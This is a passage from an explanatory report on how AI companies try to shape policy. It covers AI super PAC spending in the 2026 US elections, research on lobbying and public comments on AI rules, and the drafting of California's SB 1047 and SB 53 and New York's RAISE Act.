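The networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary in a Manhattan congressional district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and a sponsor of the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for frontier developers. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and other groups that favour regulation brought the total on his side to about $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Bores lost in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another Assembly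 member, who won 39% of the vote.

Bores's defeat was probably only a small win for Leading the Future. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to new data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) describes. On election night he told the AI companies on both sides not to expect any favours. He was also the favourite before the votes came in and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leading the Future, which spent $8 million, got what it wanted if its aim was to keep Bores personally out of Congress, but not if it was to keep out supporters of state safety laws.

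The attack may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin is not neutral, and Public First was also spending by then, so nobody can say how much the backlash helped him.

After that primary the networks became more cautious. Sledge matched FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was and found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's network spent about $5 million in support of the Republican, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. These are the most informative results, drawn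 from the FEC-based tallies in Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | Network and side taken | Approximate amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Public First, for Bores | $15 million | Bores lost |
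| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (Republican) | $5 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,000 | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $260,000 | Moskowitz won |
| Florida 25th district | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,000 | Singer lost |
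| Colorado 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | $960,000 | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Neither network did well in the races in the table, which leaves out the safe seats, where the candidates they backed mostly won. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

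Counting every race can make a super PAC's record look much better, because it can raise its win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. The technology writer Molly White went through the same races and found that it had won all 74 where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to losers, according to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. Measuring the effect of the money would require knowing how the candidates would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

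The losses are also ambiguous evidence. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and half of Leading the Future's spending had gone to support Republicans, many of whom would probably have lost without any AI money. Andrews's nickname for Graham suggests that the money lost Graham some votes, and on the same night voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But anger about data centres is mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, and is not the same as support for safety testing of advanced models. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to Rogelberg.

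### From seats to policy

Even a candidate who wins clearly still has to take office, get onto a relevant committee, and face a vote that their support could change before the win affects policy. In the House, they would have one vote out of 435. Before the New York primary, White told public radio that a single junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI law in the next couple of years (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

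White thought the money was mainly a message to other politicians, and so does Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. On this account, Leading the Future wants legislators to believe that sponsoring an AI bill without the industry's agreement will bring millions of dollars in attack ads, while Public First wants them to believe that they will get help. If that works, the effect would be on bills that are never introduced, which election results would not show.

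But such a threat depends on winning elections. Fairshake claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of cryptocurrency, lost in 2024. Two years later the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning to the Senate, and Brown won. White argues that members of Congress now have much less reason to fear the network. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future after the races in New York and South Carolina. The threats also failed to sway at least one politician. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, refused to abandon the cause after the White House pressed for an AI transparency bill to be withdrawn. Fiefia then campaigned against AI super PAC money and won a state Senate race in June, Axios reported.

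One defiant legislator does not show how many others kept quiet. To find out, a researcher would have to compare legislators' behaviour before and after the money arrived, checking whether sponsors of AI bills withdrew them or whether members who had spoken up for state laws later voted to override them. The FEC filings give the dates and amounts needed for such a study, but they don't show whether the money changed anyone's behaviour.

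### What studies of influence counted

Lobbying and election spending are only two of the ways in which companies can affect a rule. For a wider list, Wei and colleagues asked their 17 experts how the AI industry influences US policy. These were the answers they heard most often:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
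| Advocacy | Pressing officials directly for a position, as lobbyists do | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for instance by funding them | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people in industry | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

Of these ways to influence policy, only advocacy regularly appears in lobbying registers. A company that pays for a professor's research, or whose chief executive impresses a senator over dinner, does not have to report it there. So the registers understate how much companies do to influence policy, probably by a lot.

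But the numbers in the table show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how well it works. Fifteen experts could be right that companies try to set the agenda even if the agenda goes against those companies. The experts also spoke in early 2024, before Leading the Future existed and before California's legislature passed SB 1047. With only 17 experts, the difference between 10 and 7 doesn't mean much.

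Birhane and colleagues reviewed earlier research on how companies sway regulators, scientists and the press, and listed 27 mechanisms in five categories. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, using 25 to check that the list worked and the other 75, all from Reuters, to see which mechanisms came up most. They found 249 instances across the 100 articles.

The most common categories were "Discourse & Epistemic Influence", which covers how companies frame the debate, and "Elusion of law", which covers breaches and disputed readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument that most often accompanied them was that regulation stifles innovation. These categories are a useful guide to what to look for, but the counts are much less useful for measuring who wins. An executive who calls a bill a threat to innovation can add to the count whether or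 not any legislator listens. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking a rule, but that doesn't mean it has won a fight over what the rule should be.

Birhane and colleagues say they are not trying to measure how much capture occurs, but they call it an emergency that policymakers and the public should act on. The 249 instances cannot support that conclusion by themselves, though the paper also draws on a large body of earlier work.

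The difficulty goes beyond this one paper, because journalists write about companies' influence when there is a story in it, and they often report a law that companies tried and failed to weaken simply as a new law. Suppose companies fight over 100 AI rules and win 30, and the press runs stories about industry influence on 24 of the wins but only 7 of the 70 losses. Companies would have won in 77% of those stories, although they won only 30% of the fights.

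The same 31 stories could also appear if companies had won 80 of the 100 fights, with stories about 24 of those wins and 7 of the 20 losses. Telling these two cases apart requires information about the other 69 fights, so reading the stories more carefully or coding them into finer categories would not help. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their 98 issues before anybody knew how they would end.

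## Public comments on AI rules

A company that comments on a proposed rule states in writing what it wants, and anyone can later compare the draft with the final rule to see whether the agency made the requested changes. Lobbying registers don't make this possible. Researchers have made this comparison for hundreds of US rules on other subjects, but they have had little to compare for AI because federal agencies have mostly asked the public for information and have seldom written binding rules.

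### Do comments change rules?

The best-known evidence that industry wins in rulemaking is *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which covers more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

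Business does not have this advantage everywhere. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence on an agency when Congress was paying attention to it. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) studied the White House budget office's review of important rules, when lobbyists get another chance to press for changes. Across more than 1,500 rules, those that attracted lobbying were more likely to change during the review. Rules were also more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. As in the EU data, business seems to do best when nobody opposes it.

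Newer studies, which follow the wording of rules more closely, suggest that comments have much less influence. Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Love's explanation, as summarised by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record that will hold up in court, while keeping the policy they wanted. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups, so a long discussion of Google's comment is not evidence that Google got its way.

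In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used a language model to extract individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, from the drafts in 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and match them to comments. The EPA changed 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed and 52% of the rest. But within any one rulemaking the link was too weak to distinguish from chance, so it may only mean that controversial rules get both more comments and more revisions. Opposition made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62% of the obligations that drew an opposing comment and 68% of those that drew a supporting one.

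Fan and Yao also report that most revisions fell on obligations that no commenter had addressed. This is limited evidence that agencies mostly revise rules for their own reasons, because Fan and Yao recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments. More than half of all comments to the EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit theirs. Some obligations that seem to have drawn no comment may have been addressed in attachments missing from the data.

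Two other studies give rough success rates for commenters of all kinds:

- *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that give feedback on proposed rules, includes a sample of 1,000 comments, each paired with a provision that the agency had changed or added. A language model judged that the final text took up the comment's own phrasing in 13.8% of the pairs and met its concern in other words in 15.8%. In 35.4% the agency had rejected the suggestion. The sample leaves out provisions that stayed the same, so the success rate across all comments must be lower.
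- *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, covers rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change the substance did so significantly less often. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to arguments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed policy because of them.

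Comments therefore seem to work better on details than on the direction of a rule. Similarly, Fan and Yao found that organisations dominated the comments on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA merely reworded, but on only 57% of those it changed in substance. (They guessed from each comment's title whether an organisation had sent it.) A company can still gain a great deal from a detail. If a safety rule applied to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, changing the 25 to a 26 would exempt every model between the two thresholds. In Fan and Yao's checks, text-similarity software could not reliably separate rewording from real changes.

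Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist who appears in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, finds that agencies respond most to coalitions that represent many different kinds of organisation. An AI developer that wanted an exemption could improve its chances by recruiting hospitals and universities to ask for it too.

### Who brings the evidence on AI

Even if comments rarely change a rule directly, they might shape what officials know. Legal scholars call it "information capture" when regulated companies gain control over decisions by supplying more, and more complicated, technical information than anyone else can check. This seems likely in AI, because the companies that train the largest models hold much of what is known about them.

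Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea. They searched the Federal Register for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "large language model". From the 208 results, they kept the 40 dockets that were strongly about AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These dockets came from ten agencies and had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers then removed duplicates from mass campaigns and comments of less than two pages, most of which came from individuals. Businesses had sent 709 of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other type of commenter.

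A language model then pulled out sentences that cited a source through a link, footnote or reference list. Tran and colleagues tested it on 101 comments they had marked up by hand. It found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of what it returned was correct. They sorted the sources into research articles, legal citations, government documents and websites by matching web addresses and using a second model to look up unclear cases. Just over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites.

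Long comments cite more than short ones, and some organisations comment on many dockets. The regression allows for both:

log(μ) = 1.389 + b + 1.261 × (log w − mean log w) + u + v

Here μ is the expected number of citations in a comment, w is its length in words, and u and v adjust for the particular organisation and docket. The term b depends on the type of commenter and is zero for businesses, so a business comment of typical length has about 4 citations (e^1.389). For universities b is 0.876, which multiplies the expected number by 2.4.

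| Commenter | Citations relative to business (95% interval) | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |

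Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the rate of businesses, but research articles at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies submit informal comments and their associations make the legal case. That would fit with commenters using the docket to build a record for later lawsuits, though *When Will They Listen?* gives little reason to think that legal arguments persuade the agency itself.

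These results are evidence against the simplest version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with references, but they are much weaker evidence against subtler versions. The model holds comment length constant, so it doesn't show whether businesses supplied fewer references in total. It estimates that a business comment about twice as long as one from a civil society group would contain as many citations. The count includes only sources with a link or note, so it misses government standards that a company discussed by name without linking to them.

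A company's main informational advantage may not need citations. If a developer tells an agency that a proposed test would take six months and would not work on its models, it is reporting on its own business, and officials may have no other source. A university cannot rebut that claim by citing research. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that businesses seem to rely more on status and experience than on outside evidence, but this does not make businesses less persuasive.

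Self-citation gives a little more support to worries about capture. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 56% cited their own organisation's work, and just 38 of them accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities, so heavy self-citation was not limited to industry. But when businesses cited their own research papers, 64% of the papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further.

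The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the range of options before policymakers, and businesses "issue advocates", who narrow it. Their data don't support that distinction, because a campaign group can cite research, statutes and news reports in support of a single policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured.

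They also did not measure whether any of this evidence influenced the rules. Many of the dockets have not produced a regulation, so there was no outcome to compare with the comments. A few state and foreign processes have gone further, such as the California privacy agency's docket on automated decisions.

### Consultations in three countries

Other governments have also asked the public about AI. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares what Australia, the United States and Colombia did with the responses. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on responsible AI in June 2023. Colombia's science ministry invited comments on a draft "roadmap" for ethical AI in January 2024. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked in February 2024 whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models, the numbers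 needed to run them. In each country, less than 1% of the population responded.

| Who responded | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 161 (36%) | 241 (74%) | 1 (1%) |
| Companies and trade associations | 136 (30%) | 39 (12%) | 18 (25%) |
| Universities and research institutes | 66 (15%) | 25 (8%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profit organisations | 65 (15%) | 17 (5%) | 3 (4%) |
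| Government bodies and others | 19 (4%) | 4 (1%) | 9 (12%) |
| Total | 447 | 326 | 73 |

The Australian column covers only the submissions the department published, out of 510. The Colombian figures are rough because the ministry's form asked more about people's backgrounds than about whom they represented.

Industry respondents did not dominate any of the three consultations by number, and in the United States they were a small minority. But their number is a poor guide to their influence. The US request contained nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few, whereas a company with a policy team could answer them all.

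Aaronson and Moreno only occasionally describe what the respondents wanted. In the US, the 81 people who commented anonymously strongly favoured open models. Australian respondents asked for specialised oversight of AI and for lasting cooperation between government and outside experts.

Australia came closest to responding visibly to public comments. Its consultation ran for two months and included several roundtables and a virtual town hall with 345 participants. During that time, an official inquiry reported on Robodebt, a government scheme that had used automation to pursue welfare recipients unlawfully, which may have made people keener to take part. In January 2024 the department published an interim response that linked concerns to planned measures and addressed points from respondents including the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.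 The department also set up a temporary expert group to design safeguards, which worked until September 2024, and promised to consider a permanent one.

Colombia allowed just over a week for comments on its draft roadmap and published the final version six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated relevant ones, but the final roadmap doesn't identify any changes made in response. The NTIA's July 2024 report mentioned the comments the agency had received but didn't show how they had affected its conclusions.

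Aaronson and Moreno conclude that policymakers in all three countries were not really listening, but their evidence better supports the narrower claim that the governments did not show how they used the comments. The NTIA's report advised against restricting open models for the time being, as both the anonymous commenters and Meta, the largest American publisher of open models, wanted. The agency may have reached that view without being influenced by either. The public record would also look much the same whether an agency listened to nobody or only to companies. The latter is a possibility in Colombia, where the government consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked the public.

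### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the US government asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan, and seven large AI companies sent detailed lists. Five months later the Trump administration published the plan, which had 30 policy goals. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh compared the lists with the plan and concluded that companies had successfully advocated for several provisions.

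The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider comments when they write binding rules. Dinesh cites this duty to argue that the similarities can't be a coincidence, but the plan is a policy statement that followed a request for information. Even when writing a rule, an agency can consider a comment and reject it, as Love's figures show. The obvious alternative explanation for the similarities is that the White House already agreed with the companies. The table compares five requests with the plan and with what the administration had said or done before.

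| Request | What the plan did | Position before the plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: exempt AI infrastructure from some federal environmental reviews | Proposed new exemptions for certain data-centre projects | An executive order in January 2025 had told agencies to speed up energy permits and cut back the same reviews |
| Meta: create a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act | Proposed to explore one | An order on the same day had sought faster use of such permits for energy projects |
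| Google, Amazon and OpenAI: override state AI laws | Proposed to steer federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules | Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" of AI in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: build federal capacity to test powerful models for national security risks | Backed more government testing, including of Chinese models | A federal institute set up under President Biden was already testing models |
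| OpenAI and Google: loosen controls on chip exports | Called for stricter enforcement | A presidential memo in January 2025 had ordered officials to find and close loopholes in export controls |

The plan goes in the same direction as the administration's earlier positions in all five rows, and as the companies' requests in four. The exception is the row where the companies and the administration disagreed. Five rows are too few to prove anything, but they favour the view that companies did well mainly where the White House already agreed with them.

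The rows are also hard to count as wins and losses. On state laws, the companies got less than they asked for. Dinesh says the funding condition amounts in practice to federal preemption, but a state that gives up the money keeps its law. On exports, the Commerce Department had already said in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden-era rule that Google complained about, so Google had won something before the plan appeared. Anthropic had asked for tighter controls, so the stricter enforcement was a gain for Anthropic and a loss for two other frontier developers.

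The Clean Water Act permit is the best evidence that a comment mattered. Meta asked for a version of this obscure permit specifically for data centres, and the plan took up the idea. Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, because no other leading AI company made them a priority. This is less convincing, since many people had argued for open models in the NTIA's docket a year earlier. Dinesh also looked only at 36 comments from AI companies, and at none from universities, start-ups or campaign groups that might have asked for the same things.

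Whether incumbents appear to win can depend on which commenters are included. OpenAI and Google, two of the largest AI companies, wanted the government to protect their right to train models on copyrighted work, and artists campaigned against them. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters in which a worker in animation and the owner of a small business serving the entertainment industry object to the companies' demand for "special carve outs in copyright law". Creative workers opposed a similar exemption in the UK's consultation on copyright and AI. The Action Plan made no proposal on copyright, so the artists kept their position under existing law. The companies did not get the protection they wanted, although they could still pursue the question in court.

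Companies may also have shaped the White House's views before February 2025. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, was a venture capitalist, and technology investors had backed Trump's campaign. If those connections explain why the administration's opinions were already so close to the industry's, comparing the comments with the plan would miss that influence. Testing this would require evidence from before the request for comments, such as emails, transition documents or drafts of the January orders. The plan only listed intentions, so companies gained nothing from most of it until an agency or Congress acted.

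### What survived from the EU's 2020 consultation

The White House needed nobody's approval to publish its plan, but a proposed EU law has to go through negotiation and legal drafting. The European Commission published a White Paper on AI in 2020, asked for comments, and proposed the AI Act the following year. In *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) asks why so much of what people said in that consultation is missing from the Act adopted in 2024. Lake argues that EU law can include only claims that can become enforceable duties, whoever makes them.

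Lake used 326 of the 440 position papers. Fixed text-matching rules picked out sentences that expressed a policy belief, about 9% of the total, and assigned each to a theme, such as innovation, fundamental rights or regulatory design. An algorithm then sorted the papers into six clusters based on how much weight they gave each theme. Companies and business associations wrote about 70% of the papers in the "industry-oriented" cluster, which stressed legal certainty and workable compliance. The largest cluster, on technical governance, included papers from companies, universities, standards bodies and campaign groups.

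Lake then ran the same rules on the White Paper and the final Act and measured how closely each cluster matched them. The measure, cosine similarity, is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a and b are two lists of theme weights. It is 1 when two texts divide their attention in the same proportions and 0 when they have no themes in common. Every cluster matched the Act less well than the White Paper. The technical governance cluster lost least and the rights-oriented cluster lost somewhat more. The innovation and industry clusters lost the most. Lake concludes that rich organisations do not hold on to their position when their claims fit badly into legal form, and that this explains the pattern better than lobbying does.

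That conclusion goes too far, because the measure captures what a text is about, not what it asks for. Suppose there were only two themes, and a company's paper was 60% about innovation and 40% about regulatory design. If the White Paper had the same balance, the similarity would be 1. If the Act was 10% about innovation and 90% about regulatory design, the similarity would fall to 0.64, whether the Act granted all of the company's requests on regulatory design or refused them all. An NGO asking for strict outside audits and a company asking to audit itself could also get identical scores.

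Much of the shift probably comes from comparing two different kinds of document. A White Paper sets out ambitions, so it covers growth and trust, while a regulation must specify who has to do what and which authority will check. Lake acknowledges this and treats it as part of the mechanism. But the industry cluster's similarity would probably have fallen even if companies had written the Act themselves. The thesis also compares only the first document and the last, so it cannot separate changes the Commission made in its proposal from those that Parliament and the Council made later. Most of the lobbying over ChatGPT-style models came after 2020, and the position papers do not cover it.

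Some proposals may have disappeared because they were hard to write as law. A drafter can turn a demand that a person be able to override the system into an article, but can do little with a demand that AI "serve society". Lake found that rights groups lost least where their concerns could become prohibitions or oversight requirements. A proposal's disappearance is therefore weak evidence that a company blocked it.

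But legal form and lobbying can work together. Turning a request into a legal clause takes lawyers, and large companies and their associations have more of them. Lake concedes that the method probably undercounts law firms and business associations, since they tend to argue through precise legal wording instead of openly stating their beliefs. If drafters favour requests already worded as legal text, organisations that can afford to write them that way will do better, even when every official is trying to be fair.

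## Frontier safety laws in California and New York

California and New York were the first US states to pass safety laws for developers of the most powerful AI models. In both states, the first bill would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final laws instead require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The legislatures published each version of the bills, which show what companies gained at each stage and sometimes who asked for it.

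### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first version, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and any other model of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have to determine whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties. A developer that could rule this out would have to certify so to the state under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, the developer would have to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and delay training or release while an unreasonable risk remained. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue standards and charge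 developers fees.

After the Senate passed the bill in May, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made it stricter, though it was later weakened. The committee put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models and added mandatory outside audits starting in 2028.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as it was, but promised to do so if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It objected most to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic wanted the state to require a plan but let the developer decide its contents. The developer would then share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

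The Appropriations Committee amended the bill heavily in mid-August. A late version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, shows that legislators granted two of Anthropic's six main requests. They deleted a rule on uniform prices for computing power and access to models, and they made the quality of a company's plan a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

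Legislators granted two more of Anthropic's requests in part. They removed the Frontier Model Division but kept the board and gave some of the Division's powers to the state's Government Operations Agency. They also limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, but the attorney general could still seek a court order over any violation. They refused the last two requests, which were to drop a duty on cloud companies to check the identity of large customers and to narrow the whistleblower section. If a partial concession counts as half, Anthropic got three of its six requests.

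Anthropic (2024) gave a similar estimate, telling Governor Newsom on 21 August that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs but said it was not certain.

Anthropic's letter is unusually good evidence of a company's influence, because it was dated and requested specific changes, several of which appeared within a month. Others may have asked for the same changes, though. Legislators also made at least one change that Anthropic had not requested: the final text started audits in 2026 instead of 2028.

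*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that OpenAI was among the bill's many opponents in Silicon Valley. Some of Newsom's fellow Democrats in Congress also objected. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that even the amended bill had "substantial problems". The Assembly passed it nine days later, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

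In the veto message, Newsom (2024) made two main complaints. The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. The first complaint is a reason for a wider law, but the law Newsom signed in 2025 has the same computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with large revenues. The second complaint fits the 2025 law better, because that law's standards are far lighter. Newsom may have heard the second argument from companies or members of Congress, or may already have held that view.

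### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics and industry experts. Its final report, published in June 2025, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and outsiders can check those disclosures.

Wiener had by then introduced SB 53, which at first only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July Wiener announced amendments that added safety disclosures and drew on the expert report. Encode AI (2025), which co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project, welcomed them. (In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft and promote it.)

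A week later the Assembly's privacy committee made SB 53 stricter, as it had done with SB 1047. It added a requirement for yearly outside audits, citing the expert report's support for third-party assessment, but delayed the requirement until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee acted despite renewed objections from technology companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare smaller start-ups.

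Legislators then cut the bill back on 5 September:

| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, then vetoed, 2024 | SB 53 before the September 2025 cuts | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10^26 operations, or of similar ability | Models over 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train, and expensive modified versions | Developers over 10^26 operations with over $100 million in revenue | Developers over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
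| Duty before release | Rule out hazardous capabilities or adopt safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Test the model and take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety protocol and a report on each model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each model |
| Audits | By the company, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Independent, yearly from 2026 | Independent, yearly from 2030 | None |
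| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fines | 10% of development cost, then 30% | 10% of the cost of computing for training, then 30%, for harm or imminent danger | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
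| Who oversees it | New Frontier Model Division | New board and an existing agency | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services, with the attorney general |

In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the cuts were made "to address opposition concerns". It listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposing the bill outright, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet as opposing it unless amended. Supporters included Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the cuts.

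Some of the smaller cuts have large effects. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the September text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. Developers would also have had to publish their assessments of the risks from using models inside the company, but now they send confidential summaries to the state instead. The new text blocks cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers.

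Some changes made the bill stricter for developers. The threshold for a "catastrophic risk" fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, and the bill now required large developers to comply with their published frameworks as well as write and implement them. The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* quotes Newsom as hoping the law would influence policy "beyond our borders".

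SB 53's lower fines are also easier to incur. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have faced a first fine of up to $100 million, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent danger. Under SB 53 the same developer would pay at most $1 million, but it can be fined just for failing to publish a document or report an incident. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

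Anthropic endorsed SB 53, contrasting its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. The law gave the company most of what it had failed to get in 2024. It allows 15 days to report ordinary incidents, as Anthropic had requested. It creates no new regulator and places no requirements on cloud companies concerning their customers, and its whistleblower section does not cover contractors.

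But SB 53 left out the liability Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic's August 2024 letter listed three essential elements of any such law, including an incentive to make safety plans work, for instance through liability for catastrophes. Without that incentive, Anthropic warned, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own plans, but it does nothing directly about weak plans. Anthropic endorsed a law with nearly all the deletions it wanted but without its main addition, perhaps because it judged this the best law available. The result is still closer to what companies without Anthropic's stated interest in liability would have wanted.

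### New York's RAISE Act

Andrew Gounardes introduced the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate on 27 March 2025. Alex Bores sponsored it in the Assembly, and Leading the Future later spent heavily to defeat his 2026 run for Congress. The first version of the bill had much in common with SB 1047. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

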